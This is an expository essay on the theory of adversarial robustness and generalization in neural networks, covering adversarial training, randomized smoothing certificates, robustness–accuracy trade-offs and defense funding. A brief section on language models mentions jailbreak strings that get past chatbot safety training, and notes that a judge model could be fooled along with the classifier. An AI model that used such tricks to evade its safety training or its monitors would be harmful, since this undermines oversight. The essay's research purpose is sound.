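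A value of 100 can end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, it moves to 107 and then stops at 108. Each round takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation.

Step 5 needs justification because the most harmful change depends on the parameters and will be different once they have moved. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the inner search has found the true maximum, the gradient at the most harmful change still gives a direction that lowers the maximum, so a designer can ignore this dependence. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss on altered images fell steadily in the experiments.

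The inner search could also have missed much worse changes. To check, Madry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but reached almost the same loss. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better. They also tried a version that used less computation by taking a single large step. When the limit on changes was large, networks trained this way learned to resist the one-step attack but still failed against the longer search.

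The CIFAR-10 network was 95.2 percent accurate after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 87.3 percent accurate on unaltered images and 45.8 percent accurate against the strongest attack tested. A network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was 89.3 percent accurate under attack. Small networks sometimes put every image in the same class after adversarial training, although ordinary training worked on them.

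### A certificate made from random noise

Adversarial training does not rule out that someone will find a better attack, whereas a certificate rules out any successful attack on one input within one size limit. Randomized smoothing is the certified defense that is simplest to explain in full, and in 2019 it was the only one that anyone had made work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

Start with any classifier f and an input x. Make many copies of x, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and run f on all of them. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Suppose that f gives this answer on a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change to x can alter the smoothed classifier's answer if the change is shorter than

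R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* works by imagining the worst classifier that fits what we know. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about f is that it gives the top answer on at least 99 percent of the original cloud. It does the most damage if its other answers all lie on the side toward which the cloud moves, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the original answer after the move is

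Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

If the change has length 1, the original answer's share of the vote is Φ(2.326 − 2), or 63 percent, so it still wins. Its share falls to 50 percent when the change reaches length 1.16. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well as the one with the flat boundary, so the proof holds whatever the size or design of the network f. The radius of 1.16 is also the largest possible, because the flat-boundary classifier would fail just beyond it.

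Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester has to estimate it. If 688 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose a candidate answer and another 100,000 to estimate its probability, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same answer, the certified radius with σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9. Each certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong.

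The table shows their results on ImageNet, with the best noise level they tried for each radius.

| Certified radius | Correct without an attack | Correct and certified | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

These radii are small. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 color photograph alters each by 0.003 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The random noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, about 170 times as great, so it masks the attacker's change.

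Smoothing also makes it harder to separate worst-case research from typical-case research. Its guarantee covers every change within the radius, but testers obtain it by measuring how a network typically behaves under random noise, and designers improve it by ordinary training on noisy images. DARPA excluded general robustness to noise from GARD, yet GARD grants later supported work on smoothing, which depends on that robustness.

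Other certificates involve no sampling. If a network's top score leads the next by Δ, and changing the input by a length r can never reduce that lead by more than K × r, then no change shorter than Δ/K can alter the answer. The smallest such K is a Lipschitz constant, which a designer can try to keep low during training. According to Mangal and colleagues, the best certified accuracy from methods without sampling had risen by more than half in the few years up to 2023 on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Their comparison considered only very small changes, of length up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

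### Robust learning can need more data

Adversarial training works much better on training images than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that fit its training images even under attack but was only 47 percent accurate on attacked test images. They proved that in some cases no training method can close such a gap.

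Their main model has two classes of data. Each is a cloud of points with Gaussian noise around a center, and the two centers are exact opposites. There are d inputs, the centers' coordinates have a typical size of 1, and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to the fourth root of d. A single labeled example is then enough to learn a classifier with an error of at most 1 percent. To resist changes of up to ε in every input, any learning method whatever needs at least about

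ε²√d / log d

examples, apart from a constant factor. A simple method that averages the examples needs about ε²√d, so the lower bound is nearly exact.

A calculation with 10,000 inputs shows where the gap comes from. Every coordinate of the centers is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The learner sees one example and uses its values as the classifier's weights. New examples from the same class score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so their scores almost never fall below the threshold of zero. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 2.5, so an attacker who can change each input by 0.5 moves the score by about 12,600 and reverses nearly every answer. If the learner averages three examples, much of the noise in the weights cancels, the attacker can move the score by only about 8,000, and accuracy under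 attack rises above 99 percent. With a million inputs and correspondingly more noise, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy of 99 percent takes about 20 examples.

The attacker in the lower bound doesn't need to study the trained classifier, because one fixed change for each class is enough. The theorem therefore also covers a shift in the data that no attacker chose, such as a fault that affects every sensor in the same harmful direction.

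Schmidt and colleagues also found a kind of data for which the gap disappears. If every input value is +1 or −1, a learner can first round each value to the nearer one, which removes any small change. One example is then enough for both ordinary and robust accuracy. Without the rounding, a linear classifier again needs many examples for robust accuracy. Pixels in MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, which helps explain why defenses did so well there. Adding a rounding step to a network made it almost as robust on MNIST as the best existing defenses, at least against moderately small changes.

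How much harder it is to learn robustly depends heavily on the data, so predicting the difficulty for photographs requires knowing something about photographs. The best-known theorem on how much extra data robustness requires applies to a particular distribution, much as the physicists' work on typical learning did.

### Sometimes the right classifier is outside the class

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) returned to guarantees that hold for every distribution. Its results concern the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of functions, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In the standard theory, a learner can succeed on every distribution exactly when this dimension is finite, and it can do so by picking the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the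 examples.

With an attacker, that method can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. In one example, there are 300 points, far apart, whose correct label is "yes". Each function in the class answers "yes" everywhere except at one spot near each of 100 of these points, where it answers "no". The class has one function for every choice of 100 points, and no two functions share a "no" spot. An attacker can move an input from one of the points to a nearby "no" spot.

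Suppose the data come from only 200 of the 300 points. One function is perfectly robust, because its secret spots are all near the 100 points that never occur. A learner who has seen 100 examples can't find it, because every function labels every example correctly and the learner can't tell the points that never occur from those that haven't appeared yet. At least half of the unseen points do occur, so whichever function the learner picks will on average be vulnerable at 50 or more of the 200 points. Its expected error under attack is therefore at least 25 percent. By combining constructions like this for every sample size, Montasser and colleagues built a class that no learner can learn robustly, however many examples it sees, if it has to choose a function from the class.

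A function that always answers "yes" would make no errors here, but it isn't in the class. The second theorem covers learning methods that may choose a function outside the class. For any class of finite VC dimension and any set of permitted changes, some such method gets close to the best robust error in the class. However, the number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

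The negative result shows that the standard theory's usual advice, to minimize error on the sample, may not work when an attacker can alter the inputs. It does not prove that adversarial training of neural networks must fail, because it involves an artificial class of functions. In practice, randomized smoothing already uses a predictor outside the original class, since a majority vote over a network's outputs on noisy copies of an input is not a neural network.

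### Does robustness cost accuracy?

The CIFAR-10 network lost about 8 points of ordinary accuracy when it became more robust. Tsipras and colleagues described a simple setting with Gaussian data in which some loss of this kind is unavoidable.

For example, suppose that one strong input matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95 percent of the time. Each of another 10,000 weak inputs averages 0.03 in the direction of the label, with noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages 300 in that direction with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the weak inputs is 99.9 percent accurate. An attacker who shifts each weak input by 0.06 toward the wrong label reverses that average, and accuracy falls to 0.1 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

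No classifier can combine the advantages of both. In ordinary data, the strong input contradicts the faint ones about 5 percent of the time, and the faint ones are then nearly always right. To be 99 percent accurate, a classifier has to follow the faint inputs in at least 80 percent of these conflicts. Under attack, they conflict 95 percent of the time and the faint inputs are wrong, so the same classifier is at most 19 percent accurate.

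Mangal and colleagues object that data like these make robustness an unreasonable demand, because two almost identical inputs can have different correct labels. They prefer to assume that inputs from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, and cite evidence that standard image datasets satisfy this. Under this assumption, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than ε. Klas Leino, one of the co-authors, showed that the simple Lipschitz check can confirm robustness exactly for at least one such classifier.

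The Gaussian example does not prove that image classifiers face an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. But even if a perfect classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. In Schmidt and colleagues' model with two clouds, a learner with too few examples misses a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Accuracy losses in practice may therefore come from too little data, networks that are too small or poor training methods.

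### Smooth networks have to be large

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than just fitting it. A smooth function here is one with a small Lipschitz constant L, so its output changes slowly as its input changes, which makes it robust. The proof assumes n examples with d inputs each, scaled to a length of about 1, and labels that are partly random. It also assumes that the examples spread out in all d directions, as points on a high-dimensional sphere do.

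The reasoning resembles the derivation of the distribution-free bound for a finite class. On data of this kind, a slowly changing function is almost constant, since most of its values are within about L/√d of their average. The probability that one fixed function matches the random part of n labels is therefore tiny, about exp(−nd/L²) if we ignore constants. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, if we ignore logarithms. For any of them to match the random part of the labels, p has to be at least about nd/L².

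A smooth fit, with L close to 1, therefore takes about nd parameters, while about n can be enough without smoothness. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 numbers each (d), so the estimates are 154 million parameters with smoothness and 50,000 without it. The larger number is probably too high for photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so a larger network is not necessarily robust. Still, the theorem is consistent with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which larger networks withstood attacks better.

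### Is the standard problem worth solving?

Most of this theory assumes an attacker who receives an ordinary input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers face that restriction, and found none where a change had to be impossible to notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will tolerate the cropping. A spammer can write a message from scratch. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

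They also tested the MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken within its limit on the size of changes to the image. When they let an attack change background pixels by any amount while leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image typically took six tries to cause a mistake and required no information about the network.

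Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for secure systems. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a system that fails against small changes will also fail against that attacker. This is correct whenever the real attacker can make every change that the standard problem allows, but many can't. A vandal with a sticker controls only a few pixels, so a car's vision system could resist stickers and still fail the standard test. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the standard attacker is too strong in this respect, since it needs complete control of the input. Their minimum requirement therefore applies better to uploaded files, which an attacker can control completely, than to street signs.

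They also point out that the distance between two images is easy to measure, but no one has a general definition of when two images mean the same thing. Researchers have extended distance-based methods to rotations, for example, by limiting the angle of rotation instead of the change in pixels. This is a good reason to start with the standard problem, but it does less to justify the thousands of papers written about it.

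Gilmer and colleagues also complained that many defenses increase errors on ordinary inputs. An attacker who submits ordinary images until one fails needs about 21 tries against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, which has an error rate of 4.8 percent, but only about 8 against the adversarially trained one. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with his colleagues about how to weigh such errors. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it reliably, and he proposed choosing a defense by how often attackers are likely to appear. If attacks always fool the undefended network, the adversarially trained one makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers supply more than about 15 percent of the inputs. A spam filter might receive that share of its inputs from attackers, but a camera that sorts vacation photographs probably would not.

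The most ambitious claim for certificates is that they end the cycle in which researchers break one another's defenses. Mangal and colleagues support it with two theorems. The first assumes that the classes are at least 2ε apart and that small changes never alter the correct label. Under those assumptions, a network's accuracy against any attacker within the limit is at least the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly with a certificate. The second theorem concerns a system that runs the certificate check on each input and refuses to answer if the check fails. If the system answers, no attacker within the limit can have changed the answer.

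An unchanged answer may still be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would pass every check. Attackers can also submit inputs designed to fail the check, so that the system keeps refusing to answer. And they can exceed the size limit, as Gilmer and colleagues did when they altered the background of the digits, because certificates end the cycle only for one precisely defined threat.

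Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument about security, at least for the examples they considered. The standard problem is easier to defend as basic science, which is how it began. Goodfellow noted that research on small changes can reveal shortcomings of deep networks and may help security later. He and his colleagues had intended the problem as a toy version of harder ones, to which its solution would carry over, but by 2018 the best solutions did not seem to do so. In the GARD call, DARPA criticized the standard threat model on grounds similar to Gilmer and colleagues', so it is hard to explain the problem's popularity by what the military asked for.

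### From images to language models

Language models have attackers with obvious motives. People who add strings of odd characters to get past a chatbot's safety training usually don't care whether the change is small or the text looks strange. Gilmer and colleagues' main objection to the standard problem was that it lacked a realistic attacker, and that objection is much weaker for language models.

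The theory is much harder to apply to chatbots than to image classifiers. Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that problems in adversarial machine learning were becoming harder both to solve and to evaluate. Earlier work on images supports this view. Image defenses had an exact goal, to keep the label the same for every change smaller than ε, and many still proved weaker than their inventors had reported. A comparable goal for a chatbot would have to cover every way of phrasing a forbidden request, and nobody can list them all.

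Evaluation is harder because there is no single correct label. A tester has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and may use a second model to judge thousands of them. Mangal and colleagues warn that when a model judges image similarity, an attacker could fool the classifier and the judge at the same time. A certificate based on such a judge would be unsound, and the same problem arises if a model judges harm.

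The existing certificates also don't fit language models well. Standard attention, which a language model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, has no Lipschitz bound, so a designer can't use the simple Δ/K check without changing the network. By 2023, researchers had proposed forms of attention that have a bound, but these had not outperformed older designs in image classification. Mangal and colleagues hoped that such networks might eventually provide some security guarantees for language models, but someone would still have to decide which changes to a sentence the guarantee should cover.

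## Did it displace the study of typical generalization?

Research on robustness probably did not displace the study of typical generalization on a large scale. Research on why ordinary networks generalize grew in the same years, and some of the same people worked on both. Defense offices also funded some of the work on generalization. That work might have grown faster if fewer theorists had taken up robustness, but nobody seems to have measured this.

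### Networks that memorize noise

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made the puzzle that typical-case theorists wanted to solve much sharper. Working mostly at Google, the researchers replaced every label on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard networks without changing any other settings. The networks fit the random labels even though the labels had nothing to do with the pictures.

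| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.6 million parameters) | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (1.4 million) | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers (1.7 million) | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

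Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

This is a serious problem for any bound that depends only on a network's design and the number of examples, because such a bound has to be the same for true and random labels. The gap between the Inception network's training and test accuracy was 90 points with random labels and only 14 with true labels, so the bound must be at least 90 points in both cases. Sharper mathematics could tighten the finite-class bound derived earlier, but not enough to explain how well this network did on true labels.

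Engineers often add regularizers, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. When Zhang and colleagues turned them all off, test accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.8 to 59.8 percent. That is a large loss, but random guessing would give 0.1 percent, so regularizers can't be the main reason that networks generalize.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we cannot solve the puzzle just by supposing that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a network could represent. The same training procedure reached networks that fit random labels, so the set of networks it can reach is not simple.

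Networks can also fit training data with real labels and still fail on new data. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, produced such networks by training on photographs of house numbers while also training for wrong answers on a second set from the same source. The resulting network classified every training image correctly but only 28.2 percent of the test images, compared with 97.1 percent for the same network after ordinary training. A theory of typical generalization has to explain why ordinary training avoids solutions that generalize badly.

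### The trouble with uniform bounds

After 2016, many theorists tried to rescue the older approach by proving bounds only for the networks that training is likely to produce. These were still uniform bounds, which hold for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, gave two reasons to doubt this would work.

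The first result came from training a five-layer network on different numbers of MNIST digits and calculating two leading generalization bounds each time. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples, but the bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as many examples, the error would fall to about 30 percent of its earlier value, while the bounds would become at least six times as large. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches.

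The second reason was a proof, which a linear classifier can illustrate. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and each input has a few numbers that indicate the correct label and another million that are noise. One step of gradient descent, starting from zero, sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, with the sign flipped for those labeled −1. On a new example, the signal moves the score by 4 in the right direction and the noise typically moves it by about 0.3 either way, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training example, the weights include that example's own noise, which adds about 32 and brings the total to about 36.

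Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the score on each example to 4 − 32, or −28, so the classifier gets every one wrong. The reversed training set was as likely to occur as the original, because positive and negative noise are equally likely. A uniform bound has to hold for all the classifiers that training might produce, on nearly all the datasets that might occur. It therefore has to hold for this classifier on the reversed dataset, where its error is 100 percent even though its expected error is close to zero. The bound can't be much below 100 percentage points, even if training could produce only classifiers that are almost perfect.

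Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network that learned to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network was accurate on new points. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified every moved point. They suggested that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny irregularities near the training points, which rarely affect new data.

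Their theorem applies only to uniform bounds on the gap in both directions, the kind existing methods produce. It leaves open whether uniform bounds could work for networks trained with regularizers. Still, it is strong evidence that theorists needed other tools to explain typical networks. The proof itself uses a kind of worst-case reasoning, since it constructs the dataset on which a good classifier does worst.

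### Four lines of typical-case research

Theorists developed at least four other approaches between 2017 and 2020, while research on robustness was growing quickly.

Textbooks taught that test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises when the model starts to fit noise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, then at Ohio State University, and his colleagues showed that the error often falls again once the model can fit every training example, a pattern they called double descent. In linear regression with 100 examples, random inputs and noise of variance 1, the error from fitting noise averages about 1 with 50 parameters, 98 with 98 parameters, about 1 again with 200, and 0.11 with 1,000. Near 100 parameters, there is little freedom in how to fit the noise, and fitting it takes huge weights. A larger model can fit the noise in many ways, and training picks one with small weights. Larger models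 may also capture less of the signal, so the total error depends on the data. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) reports that the test loss of image classifiers similarly kept falling as already large networks grew.

The neural tangent kernel describes very wide networks. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018 at EPFL, a university in Switzerland. They showed that the wider a network is, the less each parameter has to move during training, so a very wide network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting parameters θ₀:

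f_θ(x) ≈ f_θ₀(x) + ∇f_θ₀(x) · (θ − θ₀).

A theorist can solve this linear model and predict what the network will learn. The kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f_θ₀(x) · ∇f_θ₀(x′), measures how much learning from one input changes the network's output on another. But a network in this limit doesn't discover new features in its data, whereas most successful networks seem to.

Implicit bias is the tendency of gradient descent to prefer some of the many solutions that fit the training data. Suppose a linear model with two weights is trained on one example with inputs 3 and 4 and a correct output of 25. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit it. Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move the weights in the direction of the inputs, so it ends at weights of 3 and 4, the smallest solution. In 2017 Daniel Soudry, at the Technion in Israel, and colleagues there and in Chicago proved a related result for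 classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest examples.

But a preference for small weights explains only part of generalization. Zhang and colleagues processed MNIST images with a filter that halved the test error of the smallest solution, even though its size rose from about 220 to 390. Most of the proofs also cover only a single type of network and are of little use for understanding others, as *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) points out.

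In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws of the kind that DARPA's AIQ call later suggested. They reported that a language model's test loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is its number of parameters, if it has enough data and training. A model ten times as large would have a loss about 16 percent lower. The scaling law describes average performance but doesn't explain why the loss follows that curve.

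American defense money was probably not important in starting at least two of these lines of research, since the neural tangent kernel came from Switzerland and scaling laws came from a company with a commercial interest in them. But an author's employer is weaker evidence than a funding acknowledgement, because a professor at any university might hold a military grant.

### Output and funding

The number of papers about typical generalization clearly didn't collapse. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, lists 11 papers that used uniform bounds to try to explain it: one from 2015, two from 2017, and four each from 2018 and 2019. The list only gives examples from the literature, and it leaves out the four approaches above. The share of theorists' papers that dealt with typical generalization may still have fallen, because papers on adversarial examples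 were multiplying quickly.

Physicists also continued to study typical generalization. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) calculated exactly what deep networks with linear units learn by averaging over all weight settings, with those that fit the data better counting more. Many of their predictions held in simulations of ordinary nonlinear networks with a few layers. Sompolinsky was one of the three physicists who had calculated typical learning curves in 1992.

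Some researchers worked on typical generalization and worst-case robustness at the same time. In February 2019, the month of the GARD call, Kolter posted both the generalization paper with Nagarajan and the paper with Cohen and Rosenfeld on certifying robustness with random noise. The Bosch Center for AI supported Nagarajan's work on the first paper and Cohen's on the second.

Acknowledgements show that defense offices also funded typical-case research. The table adds three papers to those already described. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) studies how a network's mistakes on new data reflect patterns in its training data. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) tests a popular explanation of why training works. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) studies why learners with limited computing power may need very large models, both for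 ordinary accuracy and for robustness.

| Date | Paper | Companies | National Science Foundation | U.S. defense | Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2016 | Zhang and colleagues | Google | | | |
| Feb. 2019 | Nagarajan and Kolter | Bosch | | | |
| June 2019 | Huang and colleagues | Xilinx | Yes | Navy, Air Force, DARPA | Sloan |
| Sept. 2020 | *Distributional Generalization* | Google, Oracle, Microsoft, IBM | Yes | | Simons |
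| Sept. 2021 | *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* | | Yes | Navy, Air Force | |
| Aug. 2022 | *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* | | Yes | DARPA, Air Force, Army | |

Three of the six entries in the table name military funders. The table can't show how common such funding was, because two of the three come from a group chosen for its GARD award and the third was included because it names GARD. But it shows that a theorist could take defense money and study why ordinary networks generalize.

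Civilian funding was also substantial. In 2020 the National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, a philanthropy that supports mathematics and basic science, began funding two teams to study the mathematical foundations of deep learning. The team led from the University of California, Berkeley received $10 million over five years, a third more than the Navy's MURI grant on the same subject. Theorists who preferred typical-case questions could therefore apply for non-military money, although this program started too late to help them in 2018 or 2019.

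### One group with both kinds of money

Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland is a useful case because it had a GARD award and also worked on ordinary generalization. If GARD money displaced that work, the group should have done less of it, but if the money helped, some of its generalization papers might acknowledge GARD.

The University of Maryland's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks* lists three goals for the award: to improve defenses against altered inputs and corrupted training data, to develop defenses with "certifiable guarantees", and to extend the theory of vulnerabilities. None of them was to explain ordinary generalization. The grant record on HigherGov, a website that tracks public contracts, shows that DARPA committed only $186,000 at first, then gradually raised the total to $3,077,884 and moved the project's end date from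 December 2020 to May 2024. The total averages roughly $116,000 a year for each of the six professors, which could support some students but is unlikely to have redirected all of their research.

Goldstein co-wrote the 2019 paper with Huang. Its acknowledgments list the Office of Naval Research, an Air Force MURI and two DARPA programs other than GARD. The paper was posted about six months before the GARD award began, so the group had received military money for work on typical generalization before it received any from GARD.

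The 2021 paper on stochastic training falls in the middle of the GARD project. Many theorists thought that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent was what made networks generalize. The researchers trained a network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at every step instead of on small random batches. It reached 75.4 percent accuracy, compared with 95.7 percent for ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 87.4 percent with ten times as many passes through the data, to 93.9 percent when they also limited the size of each step, and to 95.7 percent when they also changed the learning rate and added a penalty that imitates a known side effect of small batches. They then removed the last source of randomness, the random cropping and flipping of images, by preparing ten fixed versions of each image in advance. The network still reached 95.1 percent, so explanations that rely on randomness alone are probably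 wrong.

The paper acknowledges MURI grants from the Navy and the Air Force but not GARD. The Navy grant is presumably the one for the theory of deep learning, since Goldstein belonged to that team. In this case the work didn't depend on spillover from robustness money, because other military offices funded it directly.

Two more of the group's papers on ordinary learning appeared in 2021. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* reports that recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, can learn from easy problems and then solve harder ones if they run for more steps. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* is about the small number of dimensions along which photographs vary. Three such papers in one year suggest that GARD didn't displace the subject at Maryland, though the group might have written more without it.

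*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* is a better candidate for a spillover. GARD supported its co-author Somesh Jha, who also had funding from the Air Force, the Army and the National Science Foundation. The paper is only partly about ordinary learning, so it is at best a partial spillover.

### What adversarial examples revealed about ordinary learning

Robustness research also produced ideas that typical-case theorists could use. The best example is the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

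E[ y·f(x) ] > 0,

and robustly useful if it stays so after the most harmful permitted change:

E[ min y·f(x + δ) ] > 0, with the minimum over all permitted δ.

They suspected that ordinary networks rely heavily on features that are useful but not robust. To test this, they built a training set in which such features were the only reliable guide to the labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
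2. Alter the image very slightly, so that an ordinarily trained network classifies it as a cat. A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat".
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random, the new network was still 63.3 percent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. Accuracy on a simplified version of ImageNet was 87.9 percent.

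Gabriel Goh found that some visible features could have leaked into the altered images and helped slightly. Leakage is a harder explanation to apply to a second version of the test, in which the target class followed a fixed rule. If every dog image is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible features will label ordinary dogs as cats, which lowers its accuracy. The new network was still 43.7 percent accurate, more than four times as good as guessing.

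This is strong evidence that ordinary accuracy depends partly on patterns that people can't see. It also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same patterns. But it doesn't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* acknowledges that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't use these patterns, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs".

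Theorists studying typical generalization would have had trouble discovering these patterns from test scores alone, because a network that uses them scores well. Some of the time researchers spent on adversarial examples therefore also helped the study of generalization.

### The shortage of theorists

The best remaining argument for displacement is that researchers' time is limited. Few people can prove new theorems about neural networks, and training more takes years, so a large grant can't quickly increase their number. If the grant pays for work on robustness, some of the hours will probably come from other questions, even if those questions are well funded.

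Some awards fit this argument. Soheil Feizi received $360,000 from the Army Research Office to study provable robustness, according to the University of Maryland's *Soheil Feizi Receives Prestigious ARO Early Career Program Award*. The program supports early-career professors, whose choice of subject may shape decades of work. Feizi later joined a $1.8 million DARPA project on guarantees for language models, described in the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. Another member, Andrew Wilson of New York University, had co-written a 2018 paper on how averaging a network's weights improves generalization. Such awards could have drawn individual researchers away from studying typical generalization, or the researchers could have just taken on one more project. The DARPA project also aims to guarantee accuracy, which is a concern of typical-case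 theory.

To settle the question, a researcher would have to follow individual theorists. They could start with everyone who had published several papers on typical generalization by 2018, and record the topics of their later papers and their students' dissertations, along with the date of any defense funding they received for robustness research. Theorists who never took such funding would be the comparison group. Sanjeev Arora's group at Princeton and Surya Ganguli's at Stanford would be worth including because both have done so much typical-case work.

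The number of typical-case papers would matter more than their share, as in the dispute over Cold War physics. If a theorist writes four such papers a year before an award and two a year after it, the award may have displaced two papers a year, unless similar theorists without awards also cut back.

### Typical-case theory in 2026

Ten years after the experiment with random labels, theorists still disagree about what makes networks generalize, which someone might take as a sign that typical-case theory was neglected. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) argues that a theory is emerging and proposes to call it "learning mechanics". It would resemble physics, with calculations from first principles that closely predict experiments. The paper cites solvable toy models and simplifying limits as work that points toward this theory, but describes the theory as not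 yet mature.

Researchers disagree about how much gradient descent contributes to generalization. Huang and colleagues argued in 2019 that good solutions are easy to find because they occupy far more of the parameter space than bad ones. A solution is "flat" if small changes to the network's parameters barely affect its performance on the training data. Flat solutions tended to generalize better in their experiments, and with many parameters, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 269,722 parameters, a region that is 10 percent wider in every direction has more than 10^11,000 times the volume, so almost any search would land in it. The title of *Deep lifts* (2026) makes a similar claim, that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer".

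But flatter solutions don't always generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which sharp solutions generalize well, and some in which flatter ones do worse. It also suggests that flat solutions may generalize poorly when there is little training data.

Disagreements this basic could result from too few people working on the problem, but we would also expect them if the problem were hard. GARD supported the theory of robustness for about four years, and Draper, the program's manager, still thought the theory had a long way to go.

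## What did the emphasis mean for understanding the goals that networks learn?

Work on worst-case robustness taught researchers little about which goals networks learn. Its guarantees cover small changes to an input, while a wrong goal usually shows up only in situations that training did not include. But alignment also requires systems that almost never do serious harm, and measuring average behavior is a poor way to check for that. Philanthropies and AI companies paid for several of the best-known experiments on learned goals. The Navy touched on the subject in 2020, and DARPA named it explicitly in 2026.

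### The agent that ran past the coin

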